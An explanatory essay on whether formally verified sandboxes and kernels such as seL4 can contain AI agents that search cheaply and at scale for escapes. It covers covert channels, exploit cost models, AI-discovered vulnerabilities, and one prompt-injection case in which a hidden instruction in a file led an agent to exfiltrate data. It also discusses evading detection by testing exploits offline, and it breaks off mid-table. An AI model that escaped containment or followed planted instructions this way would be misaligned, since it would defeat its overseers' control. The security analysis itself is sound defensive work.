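# Can formally verified containment hold against AI agents that search exhaustively for a way out?

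## What containment means and what an exhaustive search would be

In computer security, containment means limiting what a program can read, change or communicate with, whatever it tries. A sandbox is the software and hardware boundary that enforces the limit. Cloud companies use sandboxes to keep one customer's code away from another's, and developers now also run AI agents in them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out by running commands or calling other software, reads the result and chooses the next step.

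A human attacker usually has to get code running on the target machine first. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that an agent's operators give it this ability by design, so the remaining question is whether it can get out of its sandbox.

Having operators watch the agent and approve each step instead would depend on their attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. A sandbox works without anyone's attention, but only if its boundary is sound. For a few systems, engineers have backed the boundary with formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets a stated specification in every case the model covers. For most, they have relied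 on testing, review and the difficulty of finding the flaws those missed.

### How a computer keeps programs apart

Separation begins in the processor, which runs code in one of two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they cannot control the disk or the network card directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and can do anything the hardware allows. The processor also translates every memory address a program uses through a page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical memory. The kernel gives each program a page table that leaves out other programs' memory, and only code in kernel mode can change that table.

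Neither mechanism is enough alone, as the University of San Francisco lecture *User Mode I* (2026) explains. Without page tables, a program in user mode could read the kernel's data with an ordinary load instruction. Without the two modes, a program could install its own page table and take control of the whole machine.

Programs still need files and networks, so there has to be a controlled way in. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *Mechanism*, a chapter of their operating systems textbook, set out the steps of a system call, the request by which a program asks the kernel for a service:

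1. The program puts the number of the service and its arguments in agreed places and executes a special trap instruction.
2. The processor switches to kernel mode and, in the same action, jumps to an entry point that the kernel fixed when the machine started. The program has no say in where the jump lands.
3. The kernel checks the number and the arguments, does the work or refuses it, and returns the processor to user mode.

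A hardware timer also interrupts the running program every few milliseconds, so even a program that never makes a system call cannot keep the processor to itself.

*The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019) traces the privileged kernel to the late 1950s, when machines began to run several programs at once and their designers worried that one program might make "accidental or fraudulent" changes to another. Designers have since come to assume a more hostile threat. MIT's *OS design* (2025) teaches students to treat user code as actively malicious and kernel code as trustworthy, but adds that any bug in the kernel may be a way in.

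Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of this machinery the contained code shares with the host, the computer it runs on. A process is a running program with its own memory map. A container is a group of processes with a private view of files, network and other processes, but it uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor sits between that kernel and the host, and it can run several virtual machines on one computer while keeping them apart.

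| | What it has to itself | What it shares with the host | How its code reaches the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory map | Kernel, files, network, hardware | System calls to the host's kernel |
| Container | Memory maps; private view of files, network and processes | Kernel, hardware | System calls to the host's kernel, often through a filter |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated devices | Hypervisor, hardware | Exits to the hypervisor |

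Code in a container may be able to escape through a single flaw in the host's kernel, if it can reach that flaw. In a virtual machine, the same flaw in the guest's kernel gives an attacker control of the guest only. Going further takes another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the code that simulates devices. gVisor's developers, who make an open-source sandbox, call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, though one that uses a lot of computing resources. gVisor's design falls between containers and virtual machines. Its substitute kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the contained code's system calls, and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel.

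Randal warns against ranking the categories. Techniques developed for one also work for the other, the difference is more of a spectrum than a divide, and every existing container and virtual machine exposes more of the host than it needs to.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Page tables and system calls control which files a program may open, but not what happens to private data it has properly received. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service program owned by someone else. The customer wants the service to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

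Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or send the owner a message. Others are stranger. The service can encode data in the bill it issues, since the owner must get a copy. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, two programs that aren't permitted to communicate can use that refusal as a yes-or-no signal. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program can recover the pattern from how fast the machine is running. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

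Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the system keeps that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out, and the customer knows about them. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information at all. (Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.)

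An agent can leak data through a channel that its sandbox permits. Anthropic reports a case involving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers for the product to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and uploaded other files over the permitted route to an account the attacker controlled. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company's engineers wrote. A containment claim therefore has to specify what may pass through the permitted channels as well as which channels are blocked.

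Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program makes no calls on any other program. This is sufficient but, Lampson conceded, quite impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. A more usable rule lets the customer determine in advance everything that goes out through legitimate and covert channels, and requires the system to enforce this, for instance by slowing the program to a set pace. Lecture slides on the paper from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but that closing the covert channel meant an "unreasonable performance penalty". According to the slides, the underlying problem is sharing itself, because the risk grows as programs share a machine more efficiently.

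A less demanding approach is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. How much this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. A channel capped at one bit per second would take about three months to leak a one-megabyte document, but less than five minutes to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key.

The defender has to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson warned that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way" of listing them all in a system of even moderate complexity. That difficulty matters more here than any single channel. Lampson's own examples covered the full range that Lampson had been able to think of. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, Meltdown and related flaws, in which processors that run instructions ahead of time, on a guess, leave traces of data they should not have accessed. Randal notes that these flaws bypass the software isolation of both containers and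 virtual machines. They are side channels, which leak information through timing, shared caches or other physical effects instead of an intended interface. Unlike a covert channel, a side channel does not need a sender who wants to communicate, so a contained agent could use side channels to read its neighbours' secrets and covert channels to send data out.

### Flaws, and the words for them

Most published escapes depend on an ordinary mistake in the boundary rather than a covert channel. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In an example from the Arpaci-Dusseaus' textbook, a program asks the kernel to write out some data and gives an address inside the kernel's own memory. If the kernel fails to reject the address,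 it has a vulnerability that could let the program read the memory of every other program on the machine.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability to gain access. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a race condition in Linux, which is a flaw where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Exploits for Dirty Cow made the operations finish in the order that gave the attacker control of memory that belonged to the system.

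A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it. Marchand and colleagues cite one that an AI agent discovered in 2024 in SQLite, a widely used database. Once a vulnerability is public, it normally gets an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. For example, CVE-2024-21626 is a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. Zujkowski's *Sandboxing Untrusted Containers with gVisor* lists it among recent escapes because it gave access to the host's files. Under the CVE Program's rules, a well-documented setting that an authorised user changes should generally not count as a vulnerability. An operator who starts a container with far too many privileges may therefore make escape possible, but the catalogue will generally not list that mistake.

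The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that contained software can influence. For an ordinary process, this includes the system calls. Most operating systems offer a few hundred of them, while early Unix had around twenty. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For a container, this includes the processor and the host's whole kernel, even the parts the contained code never calls, because a fault anywhere in the kernel can break the container's isolation.

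The size of a program matters for both containment and exhaustive search. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) compares QEMU, which has more than 1.4 million lines of code, with Amazon's Firecracker, which has 50,000. Both programs set up virtual machines and simulate their devices. The smaller program has fewer places for a mistake, but it may still contain one.

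### What "exhaustively" can mean

An exhaustive search, taken literally, tries every input, which is practical for very small inputs. A four-byte input has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a machine testing a million per second finishes in 72 minutes. The same machine would need about 585,000 years for eight bytes. A 64-byte input has 2^512 values, or about 10^154. A billion machines, each testing a trillion inputs per second since the beginning of the universe, would have tested roughly 10^39 of them. Real kernels are even harder to test this way, because their response depends on the order and timing of earlier calls as well as on the current one. No improvement in AI changes this arithmetic. A proof avoids testing each value by reasoning about all of them together, much as algebra shows that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding every pair.

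Code is finite, and an agent can plausibly read every line of a large sandbox component, which few human reviewers would ever do. QEMU has 1.4 million lines, or 14 million tokens at a rough ten tokens per line (a token is the word fragment in which language models read and write). Marchand and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt in their longer runs. Even so, reading every line doesn't guarantee understanding every consequence. Many flaws lie in how distant pieces of code interact, and 1.4 million lines make about a trillion pairs. Some flaws are not in the source at all. Nobody could have found Spectre by reading a hypervisor's code without also knowing how the underlying processor behaves.

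A search can also be exhaustive over known classes of flaw, checking the target for every kind of mistake on record. This is the most practical of the three, and a patient agent could come close to completing it. Marchand and colleagues built their test of container escapes this way, with 18 tasks drawn from documented classes. They left out zero-days because these are open-ended and keep changing. Lampson's limit applies again, since a list contains only what somebody has thought of. The researchers encountered this limit while building the test, when they found four escape paths they had not intended, including default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine.

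In practice, agents do a guided search. An agent reads some of the code, guesses where a mistake might be, writes a test, runs it and uses the result to choose the next guess. It skips nearly all of the 10^154 inputs because it has reasons to think they won't expose a mistake, and it can be wrong about that. Unlike a skilled person doing the same work, an agent is cheap, can run as thousands of copies in parallel, and does not get bored. In the escape tests, many attempts cost on the order of a dollar.

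The price of an attempt matters because small chances add up. If one attempt finds a way out with probability p, then n independent attempts find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of finding a way out, and at a dollar each they cost $5,000. Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's guesses, so attempts are not really independent and the true probability would be lower. The formula still shows the difference between a tiny p and a p of zero, which look the same from outside after a thousand failures. More attempts will eventually work if p is tiny, but no number of attempts will work if p is zero because there is no way out.

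Much of practical security has accepted a tiny probability p that any one attack attempt succeeds. gVisor's developers (2019) assumed that any boundary might fall "with enough time and resources", and aimed to make an attack as costly and slow as possible at every layer. In a simple model, an attacker who pays c for each attempt should expect to spend about c/p before succeeding. Good engineering lowers p, and the scarcity of skilled people used to keep c high. For any fixed p above zero, the expected total falls towards zero as c does. A verified kernel such as seL4 is an attempt to make p exactly zero for certain violations, on stated assumptions. The question is which containment claims would still hold against an adversary whose search cost falls towards zero.

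## Guarantees by proof and guarantees by search cost

A proof guarantee is a containment claim of this form: for every action sequence of the contained program, property P holds, given assumptions A. P might be that the program never changes another program's memory, and A might include that the processor behaves as its manual describes. In symbols, with s standing for any sequence of actions:

A ⇒ ∀s P(s)

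This statement does not depend on the program's intelligence. The proof covers every sequence an agent could try, so no amount of search will produce a violation as long as A is true. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for the software that carries out an agent's actions, treating the AI as a source that may choose any action the software accepts. If a violation occurs, some part of A must be false. An attacker can therefore only look for a false assumption or do damage that P does not forbid.

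A search-cost guarantee is weaker than a proof. It means only that searchers with a certain level of ability, using a certain amount of resources, did not find a way out. Predicting that the sandbox will hold also requires assuming that future attackers will be no better at searching and won't use many more resources. If either assumption stops being true, the guarantee may no longer hold, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

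### Three definitions of security

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what security proofs are worth, separate three things that people may mean when they call a system secure:

- It withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period.
- It withstands all possible attacks.
- It withstands every attack that is feasible for attackers with stated powers of computation and observation.

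A record without escapes supports only the claim that a sandbox has withstood the attacks actually made on it, and there may have been none. No method establishes that a real system withstands all possible attacks, although Murray and van Oorschot think non-experts take "proved secure" to mean this. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned the verified kernel seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the seL4 project explained on its website why its proofs do not guarantee this.

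Proof guarantees fit the definition based on feasible attacks. They usually put no limit on the attacker's computation but limit what the attacker can observe. In one proof that Murray and van Oorschot examine, Khakpour and colleagues showed that a program on a certain type of ARM processor cannot leak information to a program in separate memory. Their model includes registers, memory and a few other pieces of state but no clock, so the proof does not cover an attacker who can measure time. Cryptography tends to limit the attacker's computation instead and let the attacker see almost everything except the key. A search-cost guarantee fixes neither limit, because what attackers can do depends on the tools and skilled people available in a given year.

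A proof also applies to a model of the system, and whether the model matches the machine is an empirical question. Engineers generally believe that a processor follows its manual because they have tested it and seen few exceptions, which is a search-cost argument. The proof therefore leaves a smaller area to search. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's verifiers, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof "does take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation" and leaves attackers and analysts with the remaining parts. The proof's value depends on how much remains and how well people have checked it.

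### Cryptography as an intermediate case

In its glossary entry *security strength*, NIST, the US standards institute, defines a cryptographic algorithm as having S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. AES, the most widely used cipher, has a version with 128-bit keys. A machine that tries 10^18 keys per second would need about 10^13 years to try all 2^128 of them, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A search a hundred times faster would still take about 10^11 years.

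This figure holds only if no shortcut exists, and nobody has proved that for AES. People trust that there is none because decades of attacks have failed. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, says that AES has been a standard since 2001 and has so far withstood every significant attack, as well as a good deal of non-public testing by the US National Security Agency.

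In 2026 AI models began to test such assumptions in earnest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost roughly $100,000 to find. One targets HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos took about 60 hours to find a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that cuts the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the new security level of the larger HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, against a target of 128. The attack on HAWK-512 remains impractical, but it takes at least a million times fewer operations than the designers intended.

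The other attack, on a weakened AES-128 that runs 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks. It is still far from practical, because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Full AES is unbroken. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. That failure is encouraging, but it is evidence from a search rather than a proof.

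Less studied schemes have done worse. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a benchmark of 191 tasks, on which each of five leading models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break. The models also found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI, which shows that a proof checked only by people can be wrong.

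The latest result concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported on December 1, in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that an internal Claude model found new methods a quantum computer could use against them. The attack would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of this family of schemes.

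Cryptography, like a search-cost guarantee, rests on an unproved assumption, but designers can calculate and increase its security margin. Each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work. Anthropic estimates that doubling HAWK's key size would restore its intended security but remove much of the scheme's appeal.

### Why bug-hunting has no comparable floor

No one can calculate a search cost like 2^128 for finding a flaw in a hypervisor. The price someone paid to find a flaw is an upper limit on what finding it had to cost, but the years it went unnoticed set no lower limit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The run that found it cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fairer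 price is the less than $20,000 spent on the whole campaign of about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

One response is to treat security as a spending race. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that defenders have to use more tokens finding flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. It compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where computers try inputs to a scrambling function until one gives an acceptable output. The argument relies on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt to attack a simulated corporate network. Each attempt cost $12,500 for Mythos, one of the models tested, and the models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. But carrying out a long attack on a simulated network is only loosely related to finding an unknown flaw in well-reviewed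 code.

The programmer antirez rejects the analogy with mining, where enough tries are sure to succeed. Repeated runs of one model on the same code eventually stop producing new ideas, and after that more runs don't help because the model's intelligence is the limit. antirez tried weaker models on the OpenBSD flaw, which arises from a combination of mistakes. They sometimes flagged individual mistakes but did not identify why the combination was dangerous.

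In the earlier formula, the probability p that an attempt succeeds can be zero for one model and substantial for its successor. Antirez's view is therefore the more worrying one for a defender, who can match an attacker's budget but cannot test a sandbox against a model that does not exist yet. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from simple mathematical models. In its simulations, basic random testing stopped finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while three more creative kinds of search were still finding them after ten years.

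### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox costs $10,000 in skilled labour and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a working exploit. The expected cost of an escape, c/p, is then $10 million. If the data inside is worth $1 million to an attacker, the attacker would expect to lose money.

If the price of an attempt falls a hundredfold, to $100, the expected cost of a success falls to $100,000, a tenth of what the attacker gains. To bring the expected cost back to $10 million, the defender would have to make success a hundred times less likely, at one in 100,000 attempts. Without that improvement, if the new searcher is also ten times more likely to succeed on each attempt, the expected cost is only $10,000.

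At the old price, a sandbox protecting only $200,000 of data was even less worth attacking, but now it is worth attacking too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes this effect in practice. Analysing a program and building an exploit cost about the same however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on widely used software. Rarely used software has been partly protected because attacking it was a poor investment, and AI agents are removing that protection.

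**Adding layers.** Adding a second layer with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failure reduces an attacker's chance to one in a million only if a single attempt has to defeat both layers at once. An attacker who can study each layer separately can break the first, keep the exploit, and then work on the second, so the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. Similarly, opening two three-digit combination locks one after the other takes at most 2,000 tries, while opening a single six-digit lock can take a million.

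| Invented example | Expected cost at $10,000 per attempt | Expected cost at $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Two layers, studied separately | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Two layers that must fall in the same attempt | $10 billion | $100 million |
| No way out | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The addition can even overstate the protection, since a flaw in something that both layers share, such as the processor, may defeat them together.

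Published results show the effort required of attackers adding up in this way. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos found two, three or sometimes four separate flaws in the Linux kernel and chained them into one exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. They warn that defences which rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become much weaker. They count address randomisation, which hides where the kernel keeps its code and data, among the hard barriers. But their own exploits got past it by using an additional flaw to reveal the hidden locations, so it looks more like another layer that adds to the attacker's work.

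In a harder test, however, Mythos found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. Their result applies only to that model and that amount of searching.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) proposes a defence that works entirely by increasing the resources a search requires. The defender adds decoys, which are harmless code that looks vulnerable, so that agents waste their budgets checking them. In the paper's measurements, checking a suspected vulnerability used 11.1 times as much of an agent's budget as thinking of it, and checking used 73.8% of the total budget. In an average run, an agent suspected 32 vulnerabilities and began to check 24 of them, and agents abandoned 63% of the checks they began. Decoys protect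 even flaws that the defender doesn't know about, but they don't remove those flaws, and an agent that needs fewer resources for each check will get through more of the decoys.

**Removing a channel.** A virtual machine without a simulated network card has no network-card code for an attacker to search. For that route, p is zero however much the attacker spends and whichever model it uses. The argument is short enough to check without formal verification, though it assumes that the device really is absent and that no other component does the same job. Removing the network connection also makes the agent less useful, because it can't look anything up or send its results anywhere.

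**Detecting attempts.** Detection makes each attempt risky as well as expensive. Suppose, in the same invented example, that every failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure triggers an alert with probability d, the chance of escaping before the first alert is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

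which comes to about 1% for these numbers. The price of an attempt does not appear in the formula, so a hundredfold fall makes no difference. A better searcher does. If p rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the chance of escaping first is slightly better than even.

Detection also depends on the attacker's failed attempts happening where the defender can see them. An attacker with a private copy of the sandbox can fail there unobserved and use only the finished exploit on the real one. Carlini and colleagues searched closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Mythos reconstructed plausible source code from the published programs, and the team did all the work offline. Alarms are more useful for protecting what an attacker cannot copy, such as a password or an unusual local configuration.

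### Hard cases

A memory-safe language provides both kinds of guarantee within one program. Languages such as Rust are designed to rule out memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. For code that follows the language's rules, this is close to a proof guarantee, because it covers every input if the compiler and its libraries are correct. But the software that runs virtual machines cannot always follow those rules, because controlling hardware requires raw memory addresses. Rust allows this in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for using the addresses correctly.

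Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a flaw in an operation of this kind, in virtual machine software that companies use in production. The flaw let code inside the virtual machine write to the host process's memory. Mythos did not manage to build a working exploit from it, which matters because a bug, a vulnerability and a complete exploit chain are different things, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) stresses. Still, the language's guarantees did not cover that operation. Memory safety also does not rule out mistakes in logic, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in.

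A heavily fuzzed parser is harder to classify. A parser is code that interprets structured input such as a video file, and fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Murray and van Oorschot point out that fuzzing also gives a guarantee that depends on an assumption: the software in use will never reach a state it did not reach during testing. This guarantee has the same logical form as one from a proof, but its assumption is almost certainly false for any substantial program, so the form alone is not enough to classify the parser.

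Measurements of fuzzing can still support a search-cost guarantee. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug required exponentially more machines. In their example, a defender fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million machines and fixes the five critical bugs found. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

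That is reassuring if the attacker uses the same fuzzer. FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, and Mythos found a memory-corruption flaw in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000 in total, found this flaw and several others. Carlini and colleagues think the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to exploit, so finding it is weak evidence of what an actual attack would cost. It does show that Böhme and Falk's exponential cost applies to a particular search method and that a different method can avoid it.

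If a proof covers the wrong property, an attacker can get what the owner wanted to protect even when the theorem is correct and every assumption is true. In the Claude Cowork leak, for example, a proof that the agent could send data only to Anthropic's servers would have been valid, but the attacker would still have received the files.

Sometimes a proof covers a slightly different system from the one people use. Murray and van Oorschot discuss WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. Dowling and Paterson added a message to it so they could apply standard proof techniques, and proved the modified version secure. Their proof did not settle whether the original was secure, or whether the added message stopped any real attack. Murray and van Oorschot also cite work on secure messaging apps that found a gap between the properties users might expect and the ones researchers had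 proved.

Even specialists can find the gap hard to spot. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem, and what it claimed about the system, well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

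## What the proofs of verified kernels and hypervisors establish

seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only a few essential jobs in kernel mode, such as protecting memory, passing messages and choosing which thread (a separately running strand of a program) runs next. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the verifiers finished on 29 July 2009 their proof that the C code matches the kernel's specification. They have since proved that the specification isolates programs from one another and that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

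### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call without explaining how the kernel achieves it. It takes up 4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and has 13,000 lines.
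3. The C code has 8,700 lines, with another 600 in assembly language. The proof leaves out the assembly and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel.

The levels differ in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready, or none. The executable specification has it search through queues ordered by priority, and the C code implements that search with arrays and memory addresses.

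A refinement proof shows that the detailed description never does anything the abstract one rules out:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification)

Klein and colleagues proved this in two stages, one for each pair of neighbouring levels, using a method called forward simulation. Let s be a state of the more detailed level and σ a state of the more abstract one, and let R(σ, s) mean that σ correctly describes s. For every step from s to s′, the verifiers had to find a matching abstract step:

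R(σ, s) and s → s′ ⇒ for some σ′, σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

If R holds when the kernel starts work, it holds after one step, and therefore after two, and after any number.

In the model, a program may change any memory or register it has access to, in any way, between system calls, and may make any system call with any arguments. The proof therefore covers every possible user program, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious".

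### A worked example with two processes

Suppose a toy kernel divides 1,024 blocks of memory, called frames, between processes A and B. Its specification keeps two sets, M_A and M_B, of the frames each process may use. The call map(p, f) adds frame f to process p's set if f exists and is in neither set. Otherwise it returns an error and changes nothing. The call unmap(p, f) removes f from p's set if it is there, and otherwise returns an error. The two sets must never overlap:

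M_A ∩ M_B = ∅

The code stores each set as a table of 1,024 bits, numbered from 0. Bit f of A's table is 1 when A may use frame f. The relation R holds when the tables and the sets agree about every frame. The code for map works like this:

1. If f is 1,024 or more, return an error.
2. If bit f is 1 in either table, return an error.
3. Set bit f of p's table to 1.

Nobody could test this by trying everything, because the tables alone have 3^1024 permitted states, or about 10^488. The proof for map needs three cases:

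- **The frame does not exist.** The code and the specification both return an error and change nothing.
- **A process already has the frame.** Both again return an error and change nothing.
- **The frame is free.** The code sets one bit and the specification adds one frame to the same process's set, so they still agree. The frame was in neither set before, so it is now in exactly one.

Three similar cases cover unmap, which can't create an overlap because it only removes a frame. Between calls, each process can write only to its own frames. The tables are stored outside all 1,024 frames, so these writes don't change them. Both tables start empty. Therefore, no sequence of calls, however long, gives A and B the same frame.

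Suppose the programmer had checked only p's own table at the second step. Any test in which A and B ask for different frames would still pass. The proof would fail when A asks for a frame that B already has, because the code sets a bit where the specification returns an error. That failure would show the verifier exactly which case the code handles wrongly.

An invariant is a fact that every step preserves, such as the rule against overlap. seL4's proof needed more than 150 invariants, including the fact that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. In the stage between the two specifications, about 80% of the effort went into invariants.

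### What the code proof found and what it excludes

The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification exposed 144 more. Many were simple, such as typing errors, but many of these could still crash the kernel or create a vulnerability. The earlier projects weren't a determined search for defects, so these numbers don't show how many a modern AI agent would have found in the same code. But the verifiers, unlike a searcher, could tell when they had finished, because no case remained to be proved.

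If its assumptions about the hardware and the unproved code hold, the finished theorem rules out buffer overflows, crashes and endless loops inside the kernel, as well as takeovers through maliciously constructed arguments. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defect in the verified code.

Functional correctness does not guarantee that the specification is good. If the specification let any program map any frame of memory, a correct kernel would let one program read another's memory. Klein and colleagues grant that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the code has "precisely the same bugs" as the specification. Part of their answer is that the specification is far simpler to reason about than the code. The verifiers then also proved security properties of the specification itself.

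### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission. Suppose program p takes a step, or the kernel acts at p's request, and the state changes from s to s′. Then for every piece of data x:

s′(x) ≠ s(x) ⇒ the policy allows p to change x

The policy is the access that the system's builder has set up. Without write access under this policy, an agent can't overwrite another program's memory, either directly or through the kernel. Programs hold their rights as capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant its use. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) also reports a proof of authority confinement, which means that these rights can't spread beyond the policy. But if the builder gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the theorem doesn't rule out their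 using it.

The foundation also lists availability, which means that one program can't interfere with another's access to resources. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) explains that when the kernel needs memory to serve a program, that program has to supply it from its own share, so it can't use up another program's memory.

Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can reveal a secret without copying it. The usual definition, called noninterference, compares two runs. Write s ~ t when an observer can't tell state s from state t. Then:

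s ~ t, s → s′ and t → t′ ⇒ s′ ~ t′

Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates noninterference with two machines, each with a public and a private register. Suppose both public registers hold 0, but one private register holds 0 and the other holds 1. If a program sets the public register to 1 whenever the private register holds 1, the two public registers will differ after it runs. The program never copies the private value, but an observer can infer it from the public register, so the program violates noninterference.

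A noninterference proof covers everything the observer could see in the model, so it doesn't need the full list of channels that Lampson thought unattainable. It can still miss a channel that the model leaves out. The seL4 Foundation states that seL4's confidentiality proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but excludes timing channels. The proof therefore rules out signalling through a kernel record, as in Lampson's example of the locked file, but not signalling by slowing down the machine.

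Code can refine a specification that protects confidentiality and still leak secrets. Suppose the specification allows the scheduler to run either of two threads, and the code chooses according to a secret bit. Both choices are permitted, so the code refines the specification, but anyone who sees which thread ran learns the bit. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies only between domains, which are groups of threads that a separate scheduler runs in turn. The theorem wouldn't cover leaks between two agents in the same domain.

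### The compiled kernel

A compiler translates the C code into the machine code that the processor runs. Heiser notes that GCC, the compiler the project uses, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is probably buggy. GCC may also give an ambiguous piece of C a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

Instead of verifying GCC, the seL4 team checks what it produced. An automatic tool compares the machine code with the meaning that the correctness proof gives to the C code. It relies on a formal model of the processor's instructions and on solvers, programs that settle logical formulas without human help. If the check succeeds, then:

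behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification)

This check rules out attacks that exploit a compiler mistake or a back door that a tampered compiler added to the verified functions. It works at moderate optimisation levels. Because it depends on several tools, its result is not a single theorem inside Isabelle/HOL, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that it still fits together logically with the other results.

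### Where each seL4 proof applies

Someone who downloads seL4 does not automatically get all of these guarantees. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists particular combinations of processor, board and settings. Together with the project's later announcements, it gives this position:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
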